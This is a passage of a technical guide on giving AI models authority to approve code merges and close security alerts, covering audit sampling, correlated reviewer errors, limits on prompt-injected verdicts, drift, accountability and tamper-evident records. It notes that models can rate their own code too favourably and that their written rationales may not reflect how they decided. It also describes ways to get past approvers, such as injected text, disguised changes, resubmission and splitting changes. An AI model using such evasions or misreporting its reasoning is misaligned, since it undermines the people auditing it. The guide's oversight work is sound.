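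| Claim about approved items | Samples if none is harmful | Samples if one is harmful | Samples if none seems harmful, but auditors catch only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% harmful | 300 | 475 | 600 |
| Fewer than 0.5% harmful | 600 | 950 | 1,200 |
| Fewer than 0.1% harmful | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,000 |

The last column matters because auditors miss things too. A company can estimate how many by planting harmful items in the audit queue.

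At Vercel, about 232 pull requests a week merge without review. Auditing 5% of them would take about 26 weeks to reach 300 samples, and auditing 20% would take six or seven. A team should therefore audit heavily at first and cut back once it has 300 samples. It should restart the count after any change to the model or its instructions, because the old samples came from what was effectively a different approver.

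Even 300 clean samples may be weak evidence that the approver works. If fewer than 1% of low-risk changes are harmful before review, an approver that accepted everything could produce the same result. A company therefore needs both random audits, to measure how much harm gets through, and planted harmful cases, to estimate what share the approver would miss. Vercel runs three types of prompt injection test each time it deploys the classifier, which must resist them all. These tests are a good way to notice that a new version has become worse, but three types of attack are too few to estimate a miss rate.

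Random audits can also adjust the threshold automatically. In the method that Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, a person checks every decision whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. The company chooses α, the share of the model's errors that may escape a check, and a step size η. The threshold then moves whenever a person finds an error:

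- If a random check above the threshold finds it, the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.
- If the decision was already below the threshold, the threshold falls by ηα.

With α = 10%, γ = 5% and η = 0.01, the first kind of error raises the threshold by 0.17 and the second lowers it by 0.001. The rise is large because only 1 in 20 confident decisions is checked, so for each error found, there are probably about 19 others that nobody saw.

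Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of errors the model makes. With these settings the limit is 120/n, which keeps the share within one percentage point of α after 12,000 errors but guarantees nothing after 50. The method therefore suits decisions with many errors, such as the data labelling the researchers tested it on, much better than it suits detecting rare break-ins or back doors. It also assumes that human reviewers notice every error in the decisions they check.

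### Taking the decision back

The company should write down what will end the approver's authority while the results are still good. Some events justify an immediate pause for the class concerned:

- An approved item causes serious harm, or the approver lets through something that a hard rule should have stopped.
- Bad approvals reach the preset number.
- The approver passes a planted case of a kind that it must always stop.
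- Random audits find a second harmful item before the company has enough samples for its claim.
- Nobody has done the audits for a month, or the logs that they depend on are missing.

The last one is easy to overlook. If the audits stop, the number of known errors falls to zero, so the approver appears to have improved.

The approver should return to shadow mode whenever its model or instructions change, though it can move through the stages faster if it does well on the stored test cases. Pausing the approver should also prompt a search of its past approvals. If an audit finds that it has been accepting a dangerous kind of change, people need to look for similar changes approved since the last test that would have caught the problem.

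Meta can pause automation for a particular use after a safety incident, and Adams and colleagues report that it permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused one. Blocking one runbook is much easier than returning all the work to people. At Vercel, reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, while each author's output rose by 46%. If every change needed review again and the number of people stayed the same, reviewers' load would rise to about 19 a week, nearly four times the current load.

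A company that couldn't absorb that would be under pressure to keep a failing approver running. Before enforcement starts, the company should decide which work can wait during a pause, then rehearse a pause for a day. The approver also has to be safe to run unattended at night. After enforcement began, Vercel's busiest time for merging moved from the early afternoon to between 6 and 10 in the evening, when fewer colleagues are probably around to notice a fault and switch the approver off.

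## How automated approval fails over time

A model approver can get worse after passing its tests, even if nobody touches its settings. The code it reads changes, its provider replaces the model, and the people who work with it change their habits. The resulting failures rarely produce an error message, so a company has to know which signs to look for.

### When the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots

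If a company tests its approver on flaws that human developers wrote and AI agents then take over most of the coding, the approver may overlook the mistakes those agents tend to make. It may have learned from much of the same data as they did. Trębacz (2025) explains in a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that OpenAI uses the same Codex model to write and review code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive, but those reactions don't measure how many flaws went unnoticed.

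Adding a second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same flaws. If each misses a share p of harmful changes and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same changes. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad changes and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of them.

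| Correlation | Share of harmful changes that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

The 0.39 was measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven makers judged whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. It is the average correlation between two models' errors, and it made the nine votes worth about two independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same maker and 0.39 between models from different makers, so mixing makers would cut the joint miss rate in the example only from 4.9% to 4.5%. Kohli didn't test code review, and the models got about a third of the main test wrong, so the correlation may differ for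 an approver that rarely errs.

Better models may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. The 60% is a rate of agreement, not a correlation, so it can't be used in the formula.

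*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote overrides a lone correct objection, so an approval system should let any single model send a change to a person, as CORTEX does with alerts.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the closest test on software. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper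 model from another company did no better than the original model. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't measure how often a model overlooks mistakes that it makes naturally. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, so a second model doesn't replace other kinds of checks.

A model can also judge code less accurately in the conversation where it wrote that code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software problems and rate whether they were correct, then used tests to find out which fixes worked. In a fresh conversation, models rated a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the rating was a follow-up question in the conversation where the model had written the fix, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Models judging someone else's code in these formats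 still scored 99%, so a company that tests its approver only on other people's code would miss the problem.

Song found a much smaller benefit from a fresh conversation, which could have been due to chance. But a fresh conversation is easy to provide, so the approver should always get one. It can't remove shared blind spots. In *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), models that reviewed their own code for security as a separate task still missed 19 of 89 proven flaws.

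A team can test whether two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws by planting flaws of the kind its coding agents tend to produce. If each reviewer misses 20 of 200 and their errors are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they have 11 in common, their errors correlate at 0.5. The remedy is to add different kinds of checks, such as running the program, testing it against rules that people wrote, and having people audit a random sample. Tests written by a model may not be independent enough. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which such tests repeated the error patterns of the model that generated the code, while human errors were more varied.

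### Limiting what a swayed verdict can do

Text that accompanies a change or an alert can sway a model's verdict. Phamous and colleagues cite research that got past 12 published defences with success rates of 71% to 100%. A company should therefore assume that some attempts will succeed and design the approver so that a wrong verdict can do little damage:

- **No tools.** The approver reads what it receives and returns an answer. It can't run commands, change files or contact other systems.
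- **A closed list of answers.** The approver can answer only "approve" or "send to a person", and ordinary software carries out the decision. Any other answer also sends the item to a person.
- **No automatic approval for unknown authors.** The model may still assess changes from new accounts and first-time contributors, but a person decides.
- **Deterministic checks that the model can't overrule.** These cover protected files, size limits and required tests, and they examine the change itself, not the model's description of it.

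Vercel's classifier has all four protections. Mergify lets a model propose changes to customers' configuration files, and likewise describes its guarantees as "structural, not prompt-wording". A fixed validator rejects any file with an invalid format. Mergify points out that a valid file can still be the wrong fix, so a person reads it before it takes effect.

Phamous and colleagues say that a successful attack on their classifier could at worst get one low-risk pull request approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker might get a dangerous change labelled low-risk. The real worst case is the most harmful change that a trusted or stolen account could make without touching a protected file or exceeding the size limit. The list of protected files therefore matters more than the wording of the model's instructions.

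Taking tools away from the approver can also make its reviews worse. Trębacz reports that OpenAI's reviewer did significantly better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines, and Xiong and Zhang's agent needed to open other files to recognise false positives. A company can keep most of the benefit of wider access by having separate software gather the material with read-only queries, as Eilertsen and colleagues' triage agent does. This limits what the approver can do, but the material may still contain an outsider's text that could influence the approver's decision.

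The clearest sign that a model has been swayed is a verdict that contradicts the facts. If the model approves a change as "documentation only" but the list of files includes a program, a deterministic check can catch the mismatch and stop the merge. A sudden rise in approvals for one author is also worth investigating. In a SOC, a similar sign is a closed alert whose only evidence of safety is text that the suspected attacker could have written.

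### When conditions change

A new version of a model can be better on average and still approve cases that the old one stopped. Its false positive rate can also be very different under the same instructions, as Xiaohongshu found when it compared models. Before switching, the team should run both versions on the same stored cases and look at each verdict that changed. If each version approves 600 of 1,000 cases, the approval rate looks stable, but the new version may have approved 40 cases that the old one stopped and stopped 40 that the old one approved. People should read the 40 new approvals before the new version takes over.

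The company should keep using one exact version of the model, if the provider allows this, and plan for its withdrawal. The service should also report which version produced each answer. Song could name only the models requested, because the records didn't confirm which versions the providers had run. Without that information, the first sign of an upgrade may be a jump in the approval rate. Running a few hundred stored cases every night would reveal the upgrade sooner.

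Upgrading the model also makes the approver's track record weaker evidence of how it will perform. If someone replaces the model that follows one of Meta's runbooks, the runbook's 60 days without an incident are evidence about the system with the old model.

In Song's experiment, two sessions of the same model often found different planted errors in the same text. Both sessions found only 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. Because a second review may miss what the first caught, someone whose change was rejected has a reason to resubmit it. If an approver has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful change on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 41% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁵).

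To keep authors from resubmitting a rejected change until the model approves it, the system can store each verdict with a fingerprint of the change and return the same verdict for identical content. An author could get around that by adding a blank line, so the system should also count rejections for the same files and send the second rejection to a person. A team can measure how often the model's verdicts vary by submitting a sample of old items twice.

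**New kinds of change.** Suppose an approver misses 5% of harmful changes in familiar programming languages and 40% in a new one. If the new language accounts for 2% of harmful changes, the overall miss rate is 5.7%. If its share grows to 20%, the miss rate rises to 12%, even though the approver hasn't changed. The warning sign is a growing share of items that differ from the test cases, such as those involving a new language, cloud service or type of log. The approver should send these items to a person until the team has tested it on enough of them.

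The decision that a risk score is used for can change too. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta built its risk score to let low-risk changes merge during release freezes, and about 20 features now use it. A threshold that worked for one feature may be wrong for another, so each new use needs its own test.

An engineer in a hurry could get around Vercel's 100-file limit by splitting a 150-file change into two of 75. Some splitting is legitimate. Intercom's approver, for example, requires smaller changes. But if many pull requests are just below the limit and few are just above it, engineers are probably splitting work to fit. A deterministic check can add up one author's changes to the same part of the codebase over a week and apply the limit to the total. The approver can then review the pieces together.

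### When the approver doesn't answer

Models are sometimes unavailable, slow or unable to give a readable answer. In Song's experiment, 14 of 540 calls to outside models failed, five because they timed out or crashed and nine because the software couldn't read the output. The original scoring counted all 14 as reviews that had found no errors, and Song corrected this only after an audit. An approval system with the same fault would approve any change whose review failed. At Vercel's volume of 400 pull requests a week, a failure rate of 2.6% would mean about ten unreviewed approvals a week, even without a major outage.

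The safest rule is that work continues only if the system has a stored, readable approval for that exact item. Without this rule, anyone who can make the approver fail can get a change through. A daily deterministic check can look for items that went ahead without such an approval, and it should find none.

During a longer outage, a company can stop the work, ask a person or let the work through. The best choice depends on how much harm the delay would cause.

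| Decision | During an outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Merge a routine change | Wait | A few hours rarely matter |
| Merge an urgent security fix | Ask a person | Waiting leaves the flaw open |
| Close an alert | Keep it open, with people taking the most serious first | An unread alert may be a real attack |
| Isolate a laptop | Use fixed rules for clear cases, and a person for the rest | Waiting lets an attacker continue |
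| Change wording on an internal page | Let it through and review it the next day | A mistake does little harm and is easy to undo |

The design document should state plainly what happens when an assessment fails. Vercel calls its system "fail-open", which engineers normally use to mean letting work through, but its failed assessments go to a person.

Falling back to human review during a model outage works only if there are enough reviewers. The example SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, and the model leaves 1,040 of them for analysts. In a four-hour outage, about 1,670 alerts would arrive, nearly ten times what the analysts usually receive in that time. Investigating them all at 30 minutes each would take more than 800 hours. The SOC therefore needs fixed rules for selecting the most serious alerts, and the model should work through the rest when it is back online.

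A second model from another provider can also take over, but only if the team has already tested it separately as an approver. The two models may depend on the same cloud service and fail together, so the team should switch off the first and check that the second still responds.

### What happens to the reviewers who remain

Most of these safeguards send difficult cases to a person, so they depend on people staying good at the job. Trębacz lists developer over-reliance among the new risks of AI review. People may stop looking for problems they expect the model to find. Direct measurements of lost skill among code reviewers or security analysts are hard to find, so companies have to watch for it themselves.

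When Vercel's reviewers had less to review, they raised security concerns more often and became moderately more thorough on small high-risk changes. But they still rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, compared with 12.4% before. If that figure comes from the same 261 pull requests as the security figure, the true rate could be between about 8% and 16%, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The extra time seems to have done more for reviewers who were already reading the changes than for those who weren't.

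Research on AI-written code is also ambiguous. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. They may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction. The paper also cites research in which people often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. Someone who has been directing an agent may be a poor judge of the result, so a colleague should review high-risk changes.

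Seeing only hard cases can also distort people's judgement. An analyst who never sees ordinary alerts may forget what normal activity looks like and treat harmless oddities as attacks. New analysts have a bigger problem because the model now closes the simple alerts they would have learned from. A SOC can train them on old cases with known outcomes and hide the model's verdict until they have given their own.

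The random sample that people already audit can serve the same purpose if every reviewer takes a share of it, because they all keep seeing ordinary items without extra work. Planted cases show whether anyone's skill is declining. The team should compare each reviewer's results with their own earlier ones on cases of similar difficulty, because comparing colleagues mostly reflects who gets the harder work. If reviewers catch fewer planted cases than they did six months earlier, the company should give them more routine items to review before it lets the model approve anything new.

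## Who is accountable, and what the record must show

An auditor can ask a human reviewer why they approved a change. If a model approved the change and nobody read it, the company has to know whether its standards allow that and who is accountable for a bad decision. It also needs a record of the model's input and decision.

### Whether a model may count as the approver

The main standards give different answers, partly because most of their authors didn't have AI approvers in mind.

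| Standard | Whom it concerns | Is a model's approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA Source track, Level 4 | Software producers who want to prove how their code came about | No, apart from exceptions for trusted bots |
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle payment card data | A model may review the code, but an authorised party must approve the change |
| SOC 2 | Cloud services and others that hold customers' data | The company and its auditor have to settle it |
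| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies listed in the US | The act doesn't mention AI, so it depends on whether the control works |
| ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53 | Organisations with formal security programmes, including US federal agencies | The general rules on changes don't exclude it |

SLSA, a voluntary specification for software supply chains, is the clearest about who must approve a change. At its top level, *Source*, the part of version 1.2 on source code, requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization" to propose and approve changes. The author can be one of the two, but if an AI agent submits the change under its own account, two people have to review it.

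SLSA version 1.2 has a separate role for automation, the "trusted robot". It may act only in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. A company can grant it a "perpetual exception", for example to merge a change that two people haven't reviewed. The examples of trusted robots are Dependabot and bots that move code between repositories, which submit their own routine changes. Extending the exception to a model that approves everybody's changes would largely undo the two-person rule. An SLSA working draft that seems to predate version 1.2 let a trusted robot "propose and/or approve" changes, but version 1.2 doesn't include those words.

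Level 3 is more flexible because the company chooses its own controls, though it must enforce and document them on every change. It could make a model's approval one of those controls and still claim Level 3.

PCI DSS separates reviewing code from approving a change. WithPCI's *6.2.3 Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released*, a page on an unofficial site that reproduces the standard, allows reviews by "manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". The next requirement, on WithPCI's page *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, applies only when people do the review. The reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the author, and management must approve the code before release. Anyone formally accountable for releases counts as management if they are neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review usually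 takes three people.

A company that relies on a model alone avoids those conditions, though oddly it would have to meet them if it added a human reader. It still has to follow WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, which calls for "documented change approval by authorized parties" for production changes.

PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, advises against making a model the authorised party. Its principles for AI say that AI systems "cannot accept or take on responsibility", so they shouldn't give management-level approval, and that a person should oversee the pipeline from end to end. The principles are guidance and don't change the standard. They also allow a responsible person to give "blanket-level approval" for patches if a risk analysis supports it. A manager could therefore approve a class of patches once and let a model decide which patches belong to it. A company would need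 to ask its PCI assessor whether the same approach works for its own code. In security operations, the council accepts that AI may isolate a machine during an attack without waiting for a person, but asks companies to consider whether attackers could exploit this to cause an outage.

In a SOC 2 report, which is unrelated to security operations centres, an independent accountant assesses how a company protects its customers' data, using criteria from the AICPA, the US accountants' institute. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) states that applying the criteria "requires judgment", and lists "points of focus" under each one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company needn't address every point, as long as it and its auditor find that its controls materially meet the criteria. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria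 for SOC 2 Reports*, the point on separation of duties means that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. This leaves open whether a model counts as somebody else for this purpose.

A company's SOC 2 description can be stricter than the SOC 2 criteria. If the company promises there that a second engineer approves every pull request, the first change that a model approves alone breaks the control, even if the auditor would have accepted a different promise. The company should change the description before it changes the process. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance company Vanta, RK asked how others word their descriptions, how to stop Vanta's automated tests from flagging every merge approved only by a model as a failure, and whether anyone had passed an audit with AI-only reviews.

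The criteria are also about to change. The AICPA is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed new criteria for how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the revision to cover AI.

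The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes managers assess their company's controls over financial reporting every year. A framework announced by Financial Executives International (FEI, 2026) covers AI that a company relies on as a control. It suggests human checks at important points, tests against known answers, comparison with a second model, and monitoring for unusual trends. The framework comes from corporate controllers and chief accountants, whose work auditors examine, so it doesn't commit any auditor to accept such a control. Comparison with a second model may also catch fewer errors than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes.

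ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for US federal systems, both call for controlled changes and separated duties. Those general rules don't say that the approver must be human. However, SP 800-53 has an optional control, dual authorisation, that requires two qualified people, so a model can't be one of them. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) reports that NIST's draft voluntary profile on AI and cybersecurity recommends making sure that staff can assess AI decisions and respond when the AI is wrong.

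### The permissive and the strict reading

Companies that let models approve code interpret the standards permissively. Phamous and colleagues write that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". They add that the model improved Vercel's records because every pull request now has written reasons, while about half of the earlier human approvals had none. The records are probably better, but a well-documented decision can still be wrong. Involving Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance in the system's design was a good precaution, but it doesn't provide an outside opinion.

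Intercom says that before it expanded AI approval, it worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the process and its evidence met SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other frameworks. The auditor's involvement makes this the best published support for the permissive reading. But this is Intercom's own account, and it doesn't describe a completed audit in which Schellman tested AI-approved changes.

Other sources call for a human approver. Scalr's *Can AI agents change infrastructure and stay compliant* argues that the approver must be a person other than the author, traceable by name. The security company UnderDefense, advertising a seminar with the accounting firm Boulay, warns that SOC 2 auditors often expect to see humans reviewing code and approving changes. Both companies sell services to customers with these concerns, but an auditor's expectations matter even when the SOC 2 criteria don't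 state them.

The permissive reading seems closer to the SOC 2 criteria, which concern whether a control achieves its purpose, but it is wrong for SLSA Level 4. Before starting, a company should get its auditor's written view on the exact wording of the control and the evidence the auditor will sample.

### When one person controls both sides

The strongest argument for a human approver is separation of duties. If an engineer runs a coding agent and can also edit the AI approver's instructions, the engineer could release anything by adding a line that describes it as safe. The log would still show one account writing the code and another approving it.

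Counting accounts therefore gives the wrong answer. It's better to count how many people a deliberately harmful change would need.

| Arrangement | Who could get a harmful change through |
|---|---|
| A colleague reviews | Two people together, or an author who deceives the colleague |
| A model approves, and the author can edit its instructions | The author alone |
| A model approves, and two other people control its instructions | An author who deceives the model, or several people who agree to weaken it |

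The last arrangement is much better than the second but not as good as the first. An author with access to the same model can privately test disguises until one works. This is harder to do with a colleague, who would remember the earlier attempts.

Agents that each have modest permissions can together have as much power as one highly privileged agent. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed company where agents in four systems closed sales, booked revenue, bought services and updated commissions. Every agent passed its access review, but in 87 cases the commission was larger than the profit margin on the deal, and nobody noticed for nine months. The case may be illustrative rather than real, but the same thing could happen in a CI/CD pipeline where one agent writes the code, another tests it, a third approves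 it and a fourth releases it. An engineer who configures all four agents holds all four duties.

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) gives the same warning about agents that work together, and says the risk is greater if they share a model, because one flaw can bias them all. It recommends treating agents like other privileged accounts, making their actions traceable and giving them only the access they need.

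A company can keep the duties of author and approver separate by storing the approver's instructions, thresholds and list of protected files where no author can change them alone, and by never letting the approver approve changes to itself. GitHub's Copilot doesn't meet these conditions unless a person has to approve changes to its instruction files.

Ona has a person merge every change after the AI approves it, and treats that merge as the approval event for SOC 2. Stark explains that engineers merge quickly because they still have the change in mind, which suggests that the change's author usually merges it. If so, the merge identifies a responsible person but doesn't add a second one, so it wouldn't satisfy Scalr's rule or SLSA Level 4. Having a different engineer merge would add the second person, but Ona might lose some of the speed it gained.

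### Who answers for an item that nobody read

Suppose an agent deletes 300 lines of seemingly unused code, and a model approves the change in October. In January, the yearly billing job fails because it needed one of the deleted functions. At least three people could be responsible.

| Person | What they answer for | What to ask in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Author, meaning whoever set the agent to work | The request, an honest description and watching the release | Did they claim to have checked that nothing used the code? |
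| Owner of the approval policy | Which changes qualify, what the model gets to see, and the threshold | Did the model receive the list of scheduled jobs? |
| Executive who accepts the risk | How much harm the company will tolerate, and the budget for audits | Should billing code have qualified at all? |

Intercom holds the engineer who ships a change accountable for the outcome, and expects them to watch it in production and be ready to roll it back. That is fair for things the engineer controls, but less fair for the approver's miss rate, which they can't influence. It also creates a bad incentive, because a policy owner who is never blamed can loosen the threshold without facing consequences. But if the policy owner takes all the blame, engineers have less reason to check what their agents did.

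PCI SSC wants one individual to be ultimately responsible for an AI system's actions, because members of a large team can otherwise shift responsibility to one another. That individual should probably be the owner of the approval policy, who should answer for every automatic verdict, while authors and executives answer for their own parts. This only works if the owner can tighten the rules or stop the approver without asking the people who benefit from its speed. Courts and contracts may divide the losses differently.

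The company can't transfer this responsibility to the model's supplier either, although a contract might let it recover some of the money. KPMG notes that companies may have limited ability to rely on vendors' controls over AI, and that AI certificates generally don't address the risks in a particular financial process. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification in October, which will raise the same question of whether it addresses the risks in a particular process.

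### Ona's rule for changing the approver

Ona's policy shows how a company can assign responsibility for an AI approver. A pull request qualifies for AI approval only if it changes fewer than 1,000 lines and doesn't touch database migrations, shared data formats, infrastructure, login and permission code, or audit logging and monitoring. The last exclusion supports accountability by preventing a model from approving a change that would damage the record of its own decisions.

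One team owns the tools that apply these criteria. A new model counts as a material change to the policy, so the Head of Product Design and Engineering must approve it. That approval means a named executive has decided that the new model's errors are acceptable. Without this rule, an engineer could change who gets approved by switching to a cheaper model, even if the written policy stayed the same.

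For that signature to mean something, the executive should first read a summary of the stored cases that only the new model approved.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a lighter approach for changes to agents in general, requiring only automated tests for minor rewording that can't materially alter the agent's behaviour. But it is hard to know in advance which edits meet that standard. Changing just one word in a list of conditions, from "and" to "or", could make many more changes eligible for approval. A company could combine the two approaches by running every edit on the stored cases and asking the executive to sign if any harmful case changes from "stop" to "approve". Swapping the model would always need a signature, because a new model can differ in ways the stored cases don't cover.

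### What to record for each verdict

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a decision without asking the people who built the approver. The record below is for the invented billing change, with its long codes shortened.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Item hash | Repository "billing", branch "main", version 9f3c…e1 | Proves which code the model approved |
| Author | Agent "cleanup-4", set to work by J. Ortiz | Links the agent to a person |
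| Approver | Account "approver-2", owned by the platform team | Shows that the author and approver are separate |
| Model version | "review-model-2026-08-14", as reported by the provider | Finds other verdicts by the same version |
| Prompt version | Instructions no. 14, hash 41ab…07 | Shows what the model's instructions were |
| Inputs | Changed lines, description, and a search of three repositories for uses of the code; stored copy, hash c80d…5a | Shows what the model could have known |
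| Fixed checks | 214 tests passed, 300 lines changed, no protected files | Separates these results from the model's judgement |
| Verdict | Approve, confidence 9 out of 10 | Shows whether the verdict met the threshold |
| Evidence | Search result 3: "0 uses of annual_totals" | Lets someone check the reason |
| Rule applied | Rule 3, unused code, minimum confidence 8 | Shows why no person was needed |
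| Threshold owner | M. Haddad, who approved it with internal audit on 2 September 2026 | Names who answers for the rule |
| Override | None (otherwise who, when, why and until when) | Reveals bypassed checks |
| Result | Merged on 5 October 2026 at 14:02 UTC, released in build 881 | Connects the verdict to what customers received |

The item hash is the code's cryptographic fingerprint. If the author edits the change after approval, the hash no longer matches and the approval should lapse. SLSA's optional controls include cancelling approvals in this way and making the discussion of a change uneditable once the change is accepted.

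In January, this record would settle much of the argument by showing that the model's search covered three repositories but not the one that holds the scheduled jobs. The approval was reasonable given the evidence the model had, and the author hadn't hidden anything. The policy owner needs to add the missing repository to the search, and can use the prompt version to find every other deletion that the model approved after the same incomplete search.

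Rejections, failures and "unsure" verdicts need records too. Without them, nobody could tell that an author had submitted the same change five times before the model approved it.

For a closed security alert, the item is the alert together with the events that triggered it. The inputs are the queries the model ran, the machines and hours they covered, and the rows they returned, including empty results. The SOC should store those rows, because the original logs may have expired by the time someone reviews the decision. At 100 kilobytes per alert, 10,000 alerts a day would need only about 1 gigabyte of storage per day.

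Confidentiality is the harder problem, because the inputs can contain passwords or customers' data. A hash proves that a stored input hasn't changed, but nobody can recover the input from the hash, so the company still needs to keep a copy. It also needs to remove secrets before the input reaches the model and give only investigators access to the copy.

Each agent needs its own account. In an example from Scalr, a log lists fifty changes made by "automation", so an auditor can't tell which agent made them or who was in charge of that agent. Scalr also recommends storing the log where the agent can't write to it.

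Acciarri and Sullivan suggest a good test of the arrangement, in which an auditor picks a transaction at random and asks the company to reconstruct the full chain behind it. A company can rehearse this every month by giving one released change to someone outside the team, who has to find the request, the verdict, the rule and the responsible people using only the records.

### Why a written reason isn't proof

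The model's explanation in the record is text it generated, and may not describe how it decided, though a person reading the record may take it that way. A model could approve a change largely because the description sounds confident, then write that the tests are thorough. The tests may be thorough even if that wasn't why the model approved the change.

Vercel's rule that the model must quote the change before labelling it reduces this problem a little. Each word a language model writes depends on the earlier ones, so the quotations can influence the label, while reasons written after the label can't. But the model may still choose quotations that support a label it was already likely to give.

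A team can check a rationale in two ways. It can use a deterministic check to confirm that every quotation appears in the change, which catches invented evidence. It can also test what affects the verdict by altering one thing at a time and rerunning the model. If an approval turns into a rejection when only the author's name changes, the name mattered, regardless of the stated rationale. If removing the evidence the model cited doesn't change the verdict, that evidence probably wasn't decisive.

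PCI SSC recommends logging the model's inputs and reasoning where possible. The reasoning is worth keeping because it helps an investigator decide where to look first, but the miss rate on planted cases is much better evidence of whether the approver works than the reasoning is.

### Why a second run may disagree

Auditors often test a control by repeating it and comparing the results. That works for a deterministic check, but a model may give a different answer to the same input. Most models choose each word partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, the servers may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the resulting small differences in rounding can change a close verdict. The provider may also have updated the model, or a search may return newer data.

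A different verdict on a rerun therefore doesn't prove that someone forged the record. Suppose an auditor submits an approved change ten more times and the model rejects it every time. If the model normally approves that change half the time, the chance of ten rejections is about 0.1%. If it approves the change 10% of the time, the chance is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). The original approval was probably unusual, so a person should look at the change, but the record could still be genuine.

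The auditor should rerun decisions with the stored inputs and the same model version, if the provider still offers it. Once the provider withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the decisions, and the stored record is the only evidence left.

### Protecting the record with signatures

An engineer who let a harmful change through might want to alter the record afterwards. A signed attestation, a statement about one particular item, makes that easy to detect. When a change is merged, the system that stores the code writes a record that includes the item's hash and signs it with a secret key, as a build system signs a finished program. If someone later changes the verdict, the time or the threshold owner, the signature no longer matches.

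SLSA uses two kinds of attestation. Detailed attestations describe how a version of the code came about, and the system must create them at the time of the change. A short summary then shows customers which SLSA level the version meets. Companies can add their own labels to the summary if these start with "ORG_SOURCE_". With a label such as "ORG_SOURCE_MODEL_APPROVED", customers could see that a model approved the change and decide whether to accept the model's approval.

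SLSA also requires continuity. If a company switches a control off, it has to restart its claim from a later version of the code. A company that turned its approver off for an hour couldn't claim the control covered every change that year.

A signature proves only that nobody has altered the record since the key's holder signed it. If the approver's team holds the key, that team can sign a false record, so the key belongs in the code storage system, under the control of people who neither write the changes nor run the approver. Signatures also don't reveal missing records. Numbering the records and including each one's hash in the next makes a gap visible, because if someone deletes record 4,127, record 4,128 still contains its hash. Someone could still delete the most recent records without leaving a gap, so the company should send the latest number and hash to an outside party, such as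 its auditor, every day.
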